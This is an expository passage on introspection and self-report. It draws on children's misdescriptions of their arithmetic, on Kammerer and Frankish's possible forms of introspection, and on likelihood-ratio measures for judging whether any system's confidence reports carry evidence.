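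But a false report can have other sources, such as a wish to please or the habit of repeating an earlier answer. A researcher can check by showing the second grader a classmate who answers 18 + 16 − 16 in two seconds and asking her how he did it. If she says that he added and subtracted, she probably holds a general belief about such sums. If she says that he saw the two 16s cancel, her account of her own method must have another source.

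### From children to other reasoning systems

A single child who solves a problem and sincerely misdescribes how she did it is enough to show that reasoning well doesn't guarantee the ability to report that reasoning. But no number of such children would show that accurate reports are impossible, so the evidence doesn't justify distrusting every reasoning system's account of its own reasoning. Many of the second graders described the shortcut correctly a few sums later.

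A child's failure to report her own beliefs doesn't explain why anyone else fails. A 3-year-old may misreport an earlier belief because the pencils in front of her compete with her memory of it, or because she doesn't yet understand that beliefs can be false. Another system might have neither problem, or might fail for reasons that don't apply to children.

In *What forms could introspective systems take?*, Kammerer and Frankish (2023) propose studying the full range of possible forms of introspection instead of assuming that every mind knows itself as people do. They define introspection as a process by which a system represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control what it is doing. They then imagine a mind that has perceptions, beliefs and desires but cannot introspect, and ask what kinds of device could let it do so.

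Devices that detect mental states can differ in how directly they do so. A mercury thermometer responds directly to the temperature, while a weather app displays it only after many intermediate steps. The devices can also differ in whether they deliver something like a sensation or something like a belief, and in whether the system can change how they work, for example through learning.

Competing theories of how people know their own minds describe different mechanisms. Nichols and Stich propose a direct monitor, Gopnik a flexible theory of mind, and Carruthers a relatively fixed mindreading system. Each could be true of some system, so we could learn which is true of people without learning which is true of anything else.

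In one of their imaginary cases, a creature cannot detect its emotions directly. A hidden system detects its raised voice and the frightened faces around it, and makes it see the colour red when it is angry. The creature would feel that it saw its anger directly, yet it would have no better evidence than an onlooker. In the outside-observer comparison, the creature and the onlooker might well perform equally.

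Other systems could also have kinds of information about themselves that people lack. Kammerer and Frankish point out that people cannot introspect when or how they acquired their long-standing beliefs, but a computer can easily record when each file was changed. A mind that labelled every belief with its source could easily say how it knew what was in a drawer. It would still have to use the labels when it answered, because a system can contain information that its reports leave out.

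Even a system with such a device might give false reports. Kammerer and Frankish allow that the device might radically misdescribe the states it detects, and that misdescribing them might even be useful to the system.

Stoljar argues in *How Not to Identify a Research Program Concerning Introspection* that their definition is too general to identify a research programme. Its breadth limits what we can conclude from calling a system introspective, because it includes inferring one's own states from one's own behaviour, which an outsider might do equally well. The definition also covers only current states, whereas most of the tests on children concerned a past belief, a finished calculation or a cause. A system could therefore introspect in this sense and still fail all of those tests.

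Comparing different systems also requires measures that don't score a system higher just for sounding confident. *Metacognitive Psychophysics in Humans, Animals, and AI* (2023) argues that such measures must separate introspection from task performance and from response bias, a general tendency to favour one answer. Suppose one system says "I'm sure" after 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, and another says it after 45% and 30%. The first says it twice as often after right answers and after wrong ones, but both systems are 1.5 times as likely to say it after a right answer as after a wrong one. Because this likelihood ratio is the same, "I'm sure" is equally good evidence of a right answer from either system.

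The ratio has to come from tests of the same system making the same kind of report. If a language model describes carrying the 1 after every addition, whatever it did internally, its report has a ratio of 1, so it is no evidence of how the model added. That result would be little help in deciding how far to trust the same model when it reports that it doesn't know an answer. Similarly, a child who misdescribes her arithmetic may be quite right that she has forgotten where the toy is.
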